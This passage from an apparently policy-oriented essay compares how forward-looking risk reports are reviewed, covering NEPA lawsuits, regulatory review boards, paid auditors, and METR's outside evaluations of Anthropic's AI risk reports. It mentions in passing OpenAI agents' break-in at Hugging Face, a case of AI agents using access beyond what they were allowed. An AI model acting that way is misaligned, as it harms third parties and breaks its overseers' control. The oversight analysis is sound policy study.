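- How severe would the effects be if it succeeded?

The agency would answer these four questions first, but it should revisit them regularly, perhaps every year, and give written reasons whenever it decided it was too early for a statement. The Commission had no such procedure and had given no consistent reasons. Based on the Commission's own documents, all four answers favored writing the statement at once.

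The scientists had not asked for an injunction, so the court only declared that the Commission owed a statement, and work on the reactor continued. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983, after its cost had risen sharply and critics had warned about the spread of plutonium.

Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) described the ruling as a large step beyond Calvert Cliffs because it reached the earliest phases of policy. The Supreme Court narrowed that reach in part in *Kleppe*, the 1976 coal case, holding that judges may not use their own factors to require a statement before an agency has made a formal proposal. An agency can therefore delay the duty by delaying the proposal. Wright's answer to the crystal-ball excuse was not at issue in *Kleppe*.

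### How the Supreme Court narrowed review

The Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under NEPA, as two Pacific Legal Foundation lawyers note with approval in their article *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Two of the Court's NEPA decisions matter most for what an EIS must contain.

*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) was about a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. An appeals court had faulted the Forest Service's environmental impact statement (EIS) because it lacked a complete plan for protecting the deer and a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously held that neither was required. An EIS must discuss ways to reduce the harm, but the agency does not have to adopt any of them, even if the project would wipe out the herd.

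White House regulations once required a worst-case analysis whenever important information was missing. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality replaced that rule with a duty to evaluate reasonably foreseeable harms, including unlikely catastrophes, if credible scientific evidence supports them. The Court accepted the change. The new rule spares agencies from studying invented disasters, but it is less helpful for a new technology because nobody may have collected the credible evidence yet.

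The second decision, in May 2025, was *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railroads, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The board's EIS was more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court in Washington still found it inadequate because it did not sufficiently study the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railroad would make possible.

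All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The Board cannot refuse a railroad because of what it carries, so the justices saw no need for it to study drilling and refining it could not prevent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, went further and said that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on an EIS's scope and contents. Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces parts of his opinion.

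According to *NEPA Declawed* (Zeeh, 2026), the majority still lets judges decide what a statutory word such as "detailed" means. But the agency now largely judges whether a particular statement is detailed enough. New York's AI law could raise the same problem because it requires frameworks to describe each topic "in detail".

The Court also held that a judge does not always have to suspend an approval while the agency fixes a flawed EIS, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. In the earlier inequality, deference lowers *p*, the chance that an author is penalized for a vague report, and leaving the approval in place lowers *F*, the penalty.

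The ruling's scope is disputed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) interprets it fairly narrowly, because the Board had unusually little power over the effects in question. An agency that leases public land for oil drilling can refuse a lease on environmental grounds, so on this reading a court could still require it to study the emissions from burning the oil.

Agencies have taken the ruling as permission to do less. By mid-2025 the White House had withdrawn the government-wide NEPA regulations, and several departments had issued shorter procedures. Some of these make public comment on a draft EIS optional. Kranz and Perls (2025) warn that cutting public comment may expose agencies to more lawsuits and slow the process.

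Lower courts still review agency decisions. In June 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states examined the approval of Willow, a large oil project in Alaska. It found that the Bureau of Land Management had not explained why the version it approved departed from the standard it had used to screen out alternatives, but it left the approval in force while the agency wrote an explanation. That August a federal judge in Florida halted the expansion of an immigration detention center in the Everglades, which the authorities had built without any environmental study. An appeals court suspended that order two weeks later, reasoning that the state had built the center and that it was probably not a federal project. The Florida case suggests that if courts defer to agencies on the contents of environmental studies, more disputes will be about whether the duty to do one applies, though two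 cases do not establish a trend.

### How often people sue

Critics of NEPA describe lawsuits as a constant obstacle, while several scholars call them rare, and both sides can cite sound data. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reports 1,499 suits filed from 2001 to 2013, about 115 a year. It estimates that agencies made some 51,000 NEPA decisions a year, so challengers took about one in 450 to court. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 100 (28%) of 355 large transport and energy projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018.

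The two rates have very different denominators. Most of the 51,000 decisions are categorical exclusions for things like snow fences, which almost nobody contests. The total is also rough, because Ruple and Race extrapolated it from the number of EISs. They also cite an estimate of about 145,000 reviews a year, which would make the rate one in 1,260.

About 41% of the cases that survived preliminary objections and did not settle concerned an environmental impact statement or a supplement to one. If the same share applied to all 115 yearly suits, there would be 47 suits for 241 final statements, or roughly one for every five. About 6% of the cases concerned an exclusion, which on the same assumption would mean one suit for every 6,600 exclusions.

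| What the study counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any NEPA lawsuit | All NEPA decisions | 0.2% |
| Court rulings on whether an EIS was adequate | Final EISs, 2001–2013 | 16% |
| Court rulings that an EIS was inadequate | Final EISs, 2005–2013 | 7% |
| Any lawsuit over a project's permits, including settled ones | 355 large projects with an EIS | 28% |
| The same, with a NEPA claim | 355 large projects with an EIS | 25% |

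The bottom rows are the relevant ones for someone deciding how carefully to write an EIS. The 0.2% figure instead helps show whether NEPA suits burden the government as a whole, and Ruple and Race are right that they don't.

The risk of a lawsuit also varies in ways that have little to do with environmental harm. Opponents challenged 64% of the solar projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample in court, but only 26% of the new highways. The sample had just 22 solar projects, so the 64% is imprecise, but solar farms are unlikely to do more damage than highways. Bennon and Wilson argue that private investors lose money while they wait, so they would rather finish the study quickly and risk a lawsuit. Public highway agencies keep revising, and their EISs took 9.6 years on average, compared with 2.4 for solar.

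The government won 63% of the cases that Ruple and Race studied and lost 19%; the rest ended in settlements or other outcomes. A suit can harm a project even when the agency wins, since the median case lasts 23 months. But judges granted temporary orders halting projects in only 128 suits over the thirteen years, so most projects could legally proceed during the litigation, although their lenders might not have been willing.

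### Bulk or insight

In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the law professor Bradley Karkkainen argued that the Act requires agencies to make comprehensive predictions before a project starts but never to check them. Agencies respond by compiling material that will hold up in court, whether or not it helps anyone decide. Karkkainen wanted them to monitor projects after approval and adjust.

Bennon and Wilson describe how lawsuits could have this effect. Judges tend to defer to an agency's conclusions about the subjects it studied, but they are much less forgiving about subjects it left out. Opponents therefore search for omissions, and agencies try to leave none by studying everything, a practice known as "litigation proofing". An early study of the Army Corps of Engineers found that the Corps put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. In a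 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed an EIS.

The 656 final environmental impact statements (EISs) that the Council on Environmental Quality measured for 2013–2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. Since 1978, the Council's regulations had recommended a maximum of 150 pages, or 300 for complex projects. Statements finished between 2010 and 2017 took a median of 3.6 years, and a quarter of them took more than six. These figures do not measure how much of the length and time is due to courts. Agencies completed 1,776 EISs in 1976 but fewer than 170 a year in the 2010s, so the recent ones probably cover larger and more contentious projects. The completion times also include pauses for lack of money or changes of plan.

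Ruple and Race defend the slow statements. They report that agencies that spend more time on an EIS face fewer challenges, and they warn that rushing could lose more time in court than it saves. The evidence is weak because it comes from a comparison of eight agencies rather than individual statements, and the relationship is not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

| Agency | Median years per EIS | Share of EIS lawsuits ÷ share of EISs |
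|---|---|---|
| Federal Highway Administration | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Defense Department (without the Corps) | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Forest Service | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Energy Department | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The correlation between the two columns weakens from −0.45 to −0.09 when the Federal Highway Administration is excluded, and highways may attract fewer suits for reasons unrelated to the time spent studying them. Even a strong correlation would fit Karkkainen's account as well as Ruple and Race's, because an agency could use the extra years to think harder or to fill every gap a lawyer might find.

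Courts very likely make statements longer, but nobody has shown that they make them less informative. Showing this would require an audit like Culhane's, applied to the long modern statements.

The *Seven County* majority urged agencies to write shorter environmental impact statements, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes. Courts' deference to agencies also gives them less reason to write long ones. The page limits that Congress set in 2023 may do less to shorten the statements, because the limits exclude appendices.

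### Court review of regulatory analyses

Although nobody can sue under Executive Order 12866, courts can examine a regulatory impact analysis (RIA) indirectly. If the statute behind a rule requires the agency to consider costs, a company can argue that the agency did so unreasonably, and the analysis becomes evidence. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a rule on shareholder votes because the Securities and Exchange Commission had assessed its costs and benefits inconsistently. The next year, the Commission issued new guidance that gave its economists a larger role in writing rules.

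Reeve Bull and Jerry Ellig compared the Mercatus Center's quality scores for agencies' economic analyses with the statutes that authorized the rules, since the statutes determine how closely a court can examine the economics. Analyses tended to be better where the agency had more reason to expect a court to examine them closely.

This result fits the idea that judges improve analysis, but the comparison cannot prove it. Congress did not assign its statutes at random, and may have required attention to costs mainly from agencies that already employed many economists, or for rules whose effects are easiest to estimate in dollars. Expensive rules also attract both more analysis and richer opponents. An agency could also raise its score by adding pages for the judge without reasoning any better. A stronger test would follow the same agencies before and after a ruling that changed how courts review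 some of their rules but not others. The Securities and Exchange Commission's reforms come closer to that, though members of Congress were pressing it to improve at the same time.

Strict review can also discourage an agency from acting at all. In 1991 an appeals court overturned most of an asbestos ban that the EPA had spent about ten years preparing, partly because the agency had not properly analyzed less burdensome alternatives. The EPA hardly used the same legal power again until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Bull and Ellig's comparison would miss this effect, since its scores don't cover rules that were never proposed.

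### No right to sue under SB 53

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue over a bad report. The state sometimes sues, as it did when it took OpenAI to court over the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody can force it to.

An outsider could also try California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful business practices. But a customer would struggle to show that a thin risk report had cost them anything, and a judge might find that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General. Suing the state looks more promising, because California courts can order officials to carry out a clear legal duty. If the Office of Emergency Services failed to publish its yearly summary of incidents, an advocacy group could probably obtain an order like the one that produced the overdue federal climate assessment.

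Legislators could add a modest private right to sue, based on Wright's breeder ruling. Under his approach, a developer that had not assessed the risk of using a model in-house would have to give written reasons for deciding that it didn't need to yet. A judge could check whether the reasons exist and are consistent without ruling on disputed AI science. If the law allowed no damages and limited suits to missing documents, topics and reasons, few people would sue merely for money.

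Even so, developers would have the same incentive as federal agencies to mention everything, and their lawyers would do more of the drafting. Outsiders could not challenge the internal-use summaries, which are confidential. A court could hold a company only to the standard in the statute. It could tell that a framework left out one of the ten required topics, but it would have little basis for ruling that two vague sentences on a topic were not enough.

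## What review by experts and auditors changes

A judge can see that a safety framework has a paragraph on biological weapons, but assessing whether the paragraph is any good takes someone who knows biology and has seen the company's test results. Many duties to anticipate risk provide for such a reviewer, who may work for a central government office, another agency, the duty-holder itself or a hired auditor. These reviewers differ in how much they may see, whom they depend on, and whether they can require the author to redo the work.

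| Reviewer | What it sees | Whom it depends on | What it can do about a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs | The draft rule and its analysis, before publication | The president | Return the rule to the agency |
| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | The draft assessment, before the Commission decides | The Commission | Reject it, though the Commission can override the rejection |
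| EPA, on other agencies' EISs | The draft EIS, usually once it is public | The president, like the agency it criticizes | Comment publicly, or refer the dispute to the White House |
| Specialists inside the duty-holder | Nearly everything, from the start | The duty-holder | Whatever their employer allows |
| Auditor of a large online platform in the EU | Company records and staff | The platform, which hires and pays it | Give a negative opinion |
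| METR, on Anthropic in 2026 | Internal data and staff, by agreement | Anthropic's continued cooperation | Publish its criticism, minus what Anthropic redacts |

The reviewers with the most access to information tend to depend on the organization whose work they review. A biologist on a dam agency's staff can read every internal memo, but the agency decides whether to promote the biologist. The EPA is independent of the dam agency, but it may not see the plan until the agency has made the main choices.

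### Central reviewers in Washington and Brussels

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, has a few dozen staff. It normally has 90 days to review a significant draft rule and its regulatory impact analysis (RIA). It can return the rule with a letter explaining what is wrong, but it seldom does. After John Graham took over the office in 2001, it returned more than 20 rules in less than a year, more than in all eight years of Clinton's presidency. Returns soon became rare again.

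The office has more influence than this suggests, because agencies usually change a draft during the review to avoid a return. In 2003 GAO reported on 642 reviews that the office had completed in a year. In about a third of them, the agency had changed or withdrawn the rule or the office had returned it. GAO then examined 85 of these rules closely, all from health, safety and environmental agencies, and concluded that the office had significantly affected 25. Outside parties had contacted the office about 11 of the 25, and in seven of those cases at least some of the office's suggestions resembled theirs. The office may have agreed with them for good reasons, but listening to interested parties in private goes beyond checking an agency's calculations.

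The review's effect on the quality of the analysis is harder to see. The 130 analyses that the Mercatus Center scored, many of them weak, had already been through this review, as had the catfish rule with its imaginary salmonella cases. The analyses might have been worse without it, and Jerry Ellig and Rosemarie Fike (2016) found higher scores where the office had spent longer on a rule. But the office probably spends longest on important rules, which agencies also analyze more carefully.

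A reviewer who works for the president will also return rules to serve the president's purposes. In September 2011 President Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, and the office returned the rule the same day. His main reasons were that the limit would burden a weak economy and that the EPA would reconsider it in 2013 anyway. These reasons may have been sensible, but they had little to do with the quality of the EPA's analysis.

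The Regulatory Scrutiny Board in Brussels uses its power to reject drafts much more often. In 2016, its first full year, it gave a negative opinion on about 42% of the 60 draft impact assessments it read. Its predecessor had sent back a similar share in the early 2010s. The board's members, who are Commission officials and experts hired from outside, work on it full-time and may not take part in making policy. The Commission publishes the board's opinions along with its proposals, so outsiders can read the criticism and check whether it was addressed in the final assessment.

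The American office negotiates with an agency until the draft is acceptable, while the board in Brussels usually issues a formal opinion on the draft it receives, so we can't conclude that Brussels is ten times as strict as Washington. A falling rejection rate would also be ambiguous, because the drafts might have improved or the board might have become more lenient.

Most departments that receive a negative opinion revise the assessment and get a better opinion the second time. The board also gives the revised versions higher scores. We would expect these results if review works, but the board is judging corrections it asked for. Some drafts also fail because they happened to get harsh readers, and these would tend to score better on a second reading even if unchanged. Independent readers could separate real improvement from these effects by scoring both versions without knowing which was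 which.

If the board rejects an assessment twice, a Commission vice-president can still let the proposal go forward. This happened with the EU's law on companies' duty to check their suppliers for abuses. The board issued negative opinions in May and November 2021, partly because the Commission had not clearly shown what problem the law would solve. The Commission proposed the law anyway in February 2022, but in response to the board it narrowed the scope and weakened the duties for company directors, and it published an explanation of how it had responded. Three years later the Commission's "omnibus" cut the same law back without an impact assessment, so the board had no assessment to review.

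### The EPA's comments on other agencies' statements

Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to publish written comments on other agencies' environmental impact statements. If the EPA finds a project unsatisfactory, it must refer the matter to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Agencies, including the EPA, have made only a few dozen such referrals in half a century. From 1984 to 2018 the EPA also gave each draft statement two grades, one for the harm the project would do and one for the adequacy of the information, so a harmful project could still get a good grade for disclosure. The EPA dropped the grades in October 2018 and now sends only comment letters, which are harder to compare.

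The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (2013) found that agencies were changing their statements in response to the comments, to reduce or eliminate environmental risks. It also found a need to verify that agencies did what they had agreed to do. For example, a highway agency might answer a comment by promising a tunnel for migrating salamanders, and the EPA would count the comment as a success without checking whether the agency had built the tunnel.

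Culhane's audit of American forecasts gives some reason to hope that the tunnel was built, since agencies' promises to limit damage held up better than their other forecasts. But those promises came from 29 projects in the 1970s, and an agency might keep a promise in its own plan more reliably than one it made to satisfy a critic. The EPA could find out at little cost by picking 50 agreed actions at random each year and asking for a photograph of each.

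An inspector general who examines only the statements also can't tell whether an agency would have made the same change without the EPA. States, fishing clubs and other federal agencies also send comments, and several of them may ask for the same tunnel.

### Specialists inside the agency

To write an EIS, agencies staffed mostly by engineers and foresters had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied these specialists at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. They could object to a bad route or a careless logging plan while it was still a sketch, long before the EPA or a court saw it, so the worst ideas might be dropped before the draft statement came out.

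Engineers had little reason to listen to a new colleague with little authority. Taylor argues that the specialists gained influence because environmental groups, other agencies and courts were watching. A biologist could warn that opponents would find the missing fish survey and a judge would stop the project. The outsiders also needed the biologist, because the statement gave them information they could not have collected themselves. If Taylor is right, an agency that faces no outside critics will tend to ignore even good specialists, and critics without specialists inside the agency will mostly receive thin documents and receive them too late.

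Taylor's argument also makes it harder to credit one kind of reviewer with an improvement. If courts made it worthwhile to listen to the biologists, and the biologists improved the projects, a study that measured only lawsuits or only staffing would leave out half of the process.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they introduce a computer system that handles personal information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two departments that were planning to use radio chips that a machine can read without contact. The State Department wanted to put the chips in passports, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted to use them in US-VISIT, a program it was developing to record foreign visitors as they entered and left the country.

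The State Department wrote a very short assessment that hardly discussed the main danger, that a stranger with a hidden reader could collect data from a traveler's passport. Homeland Security published much fuller assessments of its US-VISIT program, which identified risks and described how the program would deal with them. Bamberger and Mulligan give much of the credit to Homeland Security's chief privacy officer, a post Congress had created. The officer had expert staff, some independence and a duty to report to Congress, and US-VISIT had its own privacy officer, who worked with the people designing the system. The State Department officials responsible for privacy had less expertise and standing.

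Both departments had the same statutory duty, so the text of the law alone cannot have produced the better assessments. The comparison is much weaker evidence about which of the other differences mattered. Homeland Security was a new department, Congress was watching its data programs closely, and another privacy scandal would have done it serious harm. The officer's independence or any of these differences could explain the results, and an equally independent officer might have achieved little at the State Department. Bamberger and Mulligan also traced how officials made their decisions, which makes their account more credible than the comparison alone, but estimating the officer's effect would require studying many more departments, or a department that gained or lost such an officer.

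The State Department improved the passport after receiving more than 2,000 public comments, nearly all of them hostile. It added shielding to the cover and a lock that opens only after a machine has scanned the printed page. The public could find the flaw that the department's own assessment had overlooked because the plan was public and security researchers could build a reader and test the claim.

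### Auditors whom the audited company pays

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each must assess how its service might spread illegal content or harm elections, public health, children or basic rights, and take steps to reduce those risks. It must then hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the Act. The auditor may not have sold the company certain other services in the previous year, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

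The first 19 services had to finish their assessments around the end of August 2023. Most became public only in November 2024, more than a year later, because companies don't have to publish until after the audit. Companies published a second round in late 2025.

The auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, marked each obligation under the Act as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Several of the biggest platforms received a negative overall opinion, for which one failed obligation is enough, so being paid by the platforms did not always keep auditors from reporting failures. Auditors can most easily check matters such as whether a complaint form works or a database of advertisements has the required fields. It is much harder for them to judge whether a platform has honestly assessed its effect on elections, because no accepted standard exists. The Commission's audit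 rules require the platform to hand over any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and an auditor without a better standard is likely to rely on them. Edelman described a similar pattern in employment law, where employers' own practices came to define what the law required.

The risk assessments drew more criticism. A group of civil society organizations analyzed the first round in 2025 and found that the assessments covered harmful posts by users at length but included little about how the platforms' design, such as their recommendation algorithms, might spread those posts. Like AI safety frameworks, the assessments listed many safeguards but gave few figures to show whether they worked.

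The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. When plants hired their own auditors, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. About half of the plants, chosen at random, instead got an auditor who was assigned by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and someone else repeated a sample of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, these auditors were also paid more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

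The experiment made all its changes at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the central pool. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much, and they would be hard to copy for AI because competent experts can disagree about whether a model's behavior in a test is worrying, whereas a second inspector can take another reading from the same chimney. Choosing and paying the auditor centrally would be easy to copy, but neither the Digital Services Act nor Illinois' new AI law does so. Both let the company pick its own auditor.

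### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out its evidence on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of them. In one section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, automating research. In May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought too small and crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

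METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. A pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown that the report's argument was poor even though its conclusion was correct. This matters because a developer that reuses a poor argument for a stronger model may get the wrong answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second review that took the planned changes into account.

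The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026), six METR researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic gave up its veto but may still require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

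A bank, however, cannot make its examiners leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because it can't get the company's data elsewhere.

METR's largest review began before the new terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

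METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

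Alongside this assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August about the same subject. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

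Since 1.97 is less than 2, it would be hard to call the public sentence false, and California's ban on materially false or misleading statements might not cover it. But the estimates are so uncertain that 1.97 and 2 are practically the same. Anthropic knew that and left it out of the public version, so readers were left thinking the acceleration was smaller and better understood than it was. The omission mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

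Only someone who could compare the private and public versions would have found this. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. It might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

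The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

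Anthropic gave a serious reason for the redactions. If the redacted pages explain how to make AI research go faster, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was there to measure. But a company that merely wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted text is dangerous and how much is only commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Less drastically, a developer could give the unredacted review to a regulator that must keep it confidential, much as SB 53 already requires for summaries of internal risk.

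### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on employees who are willing to explain what the data mean. This relationship became part of a dispute at OpenAI, which announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

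OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

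Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can sincerely worry about safety and still break a reasonable rule on confidential data, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge the case, someone would have to see what the three shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

Other employees have to decide how to behave without knowing which account is right. The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement. If staff now ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, the evaluator will learn less, even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss all three.

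SB 53 protects whistleblowers only when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list leaves out outside evaluators, even those the company invited in. Legislators could add evaluators whom the developer has engaged and let them receive confidential information under the same duty of secrecy as staff. Taylor's biologists had influence because outsiders would eventually read the statement and could sue the agency. An AI company's safety staff have fewer such allies, so it is more important that they can safely reach the ones they have.

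### Regular outside review

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an outside party regularly check whether a company follows its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure both outsiders and the company's leadership. The drawbacks they list are cost, the risk of leaked secrets, and damage to the company's reputation if the findings are bad. For each practical question, such as who should do the review and how much to publish, they describe options from minimal to comprehensive, so a company could start small.

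Like the Illinois audits, such a review would not catch a weak framework. The Illinois Senate passed the bill requiring those audits by 52 votes to 5, according to the news site Capitol Wolf. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal, goes further than both kinds of review. Its auditors would have deep access to non-public information and would examine the company's safety decisions, information security and internal use of models, as well as the products it sells.

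The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, distinguishes between assessments that confirm a developer's work and those that test its claims by other methods. METR mostly did the first in its May review, checking whether Anthropic's survey supported the conclusion. A confirming review is cheaper and can catch a miscounted answer, but it may miss a danger that the developer never looked for. The EPA has a similar problem when it comments on an environmental impact statement without doing its own field surveys.

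Massachusetts may become the first state to require independent testing of the models themselves. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state Senate passed the requirement on 24 July 2026 as one section of an economic development bill. The House had already passed its own version by 148 votes to 2, without any provisions on frontier AI. Six negotiators began trying to reconcile the two versions on 30 July and were still in talks on 3 December. The bill will die unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January 2027.

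Under the Senate's proposal, large developers would have to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* would have required developers to update their risk reports at least every 180 days and compare each type of risk with its level in the previous report. This comparison is useful regardless of who does the testing, because it is harder for a company to write that a risk hasn't changed when the model can now do much more than to write that the risk is "low" twice a year.

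Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal. OpenAI warned that it would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them.

The financial cost is small for companies of this size. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work. If an evaluator costs $600,000 a year with overheads, three such assessments would cost just under $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. METR examined only one kind of risk, but even ten times as much work would cost less than an hour and a half of revenue. The company's own staff would also lose time to interviews and data requests, which may bother managers more than the expense.

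Qualified evaluators are scarcer than money. Singer and colleagues' guide to SB 53 calls on California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, and the guide's own contributors illustrate the scarcity. One writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. A law that suddenly required three evaluations a year from every large developer could push companies toward whichever firm had staff available. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said when it announced the hire that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself, and that no standards for such evaluations existed yet.

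Objections about secrecy are harder to answer. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models may work for a competitor the following year, and a stolen laptop could expose several companies' secrets at once. Secure rooms, limits on note-taking and waiting periods before changing jobs would reduce these risks, but each makes the work slower or the job less attractive. Publishing less would also protect secrets, but the public would then get what METR's readers got in November, a conclusion from people they have some reason to trust, with little of the evidence behind it.

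## What happens to the author of an inadequate report

METR could tell the public that part of Anthropic's risk report was poorly argued, but it could not penalize Anthropic. US bank regulators can penalize large banks for one kind of inadequate forward-looking report, the plans banks write for their own collapse, and they have done so.

### Banks' living wills

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, two years after the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers spread panic through the financial system. The Act requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, usually called living wills. A plan must show how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without dragging other firms down. The process has four steps:

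1. The bank files its plan with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The public sees only part of it.
2. If both agencies find the plan "not credible", they send the bank a list of deficiencies and a deadline.
3. If the revised plan still fails, the agencies can make the bank hold more capital or cash, or limit its growth and activities.
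4. If the bank has not fixed the plan two years after that, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

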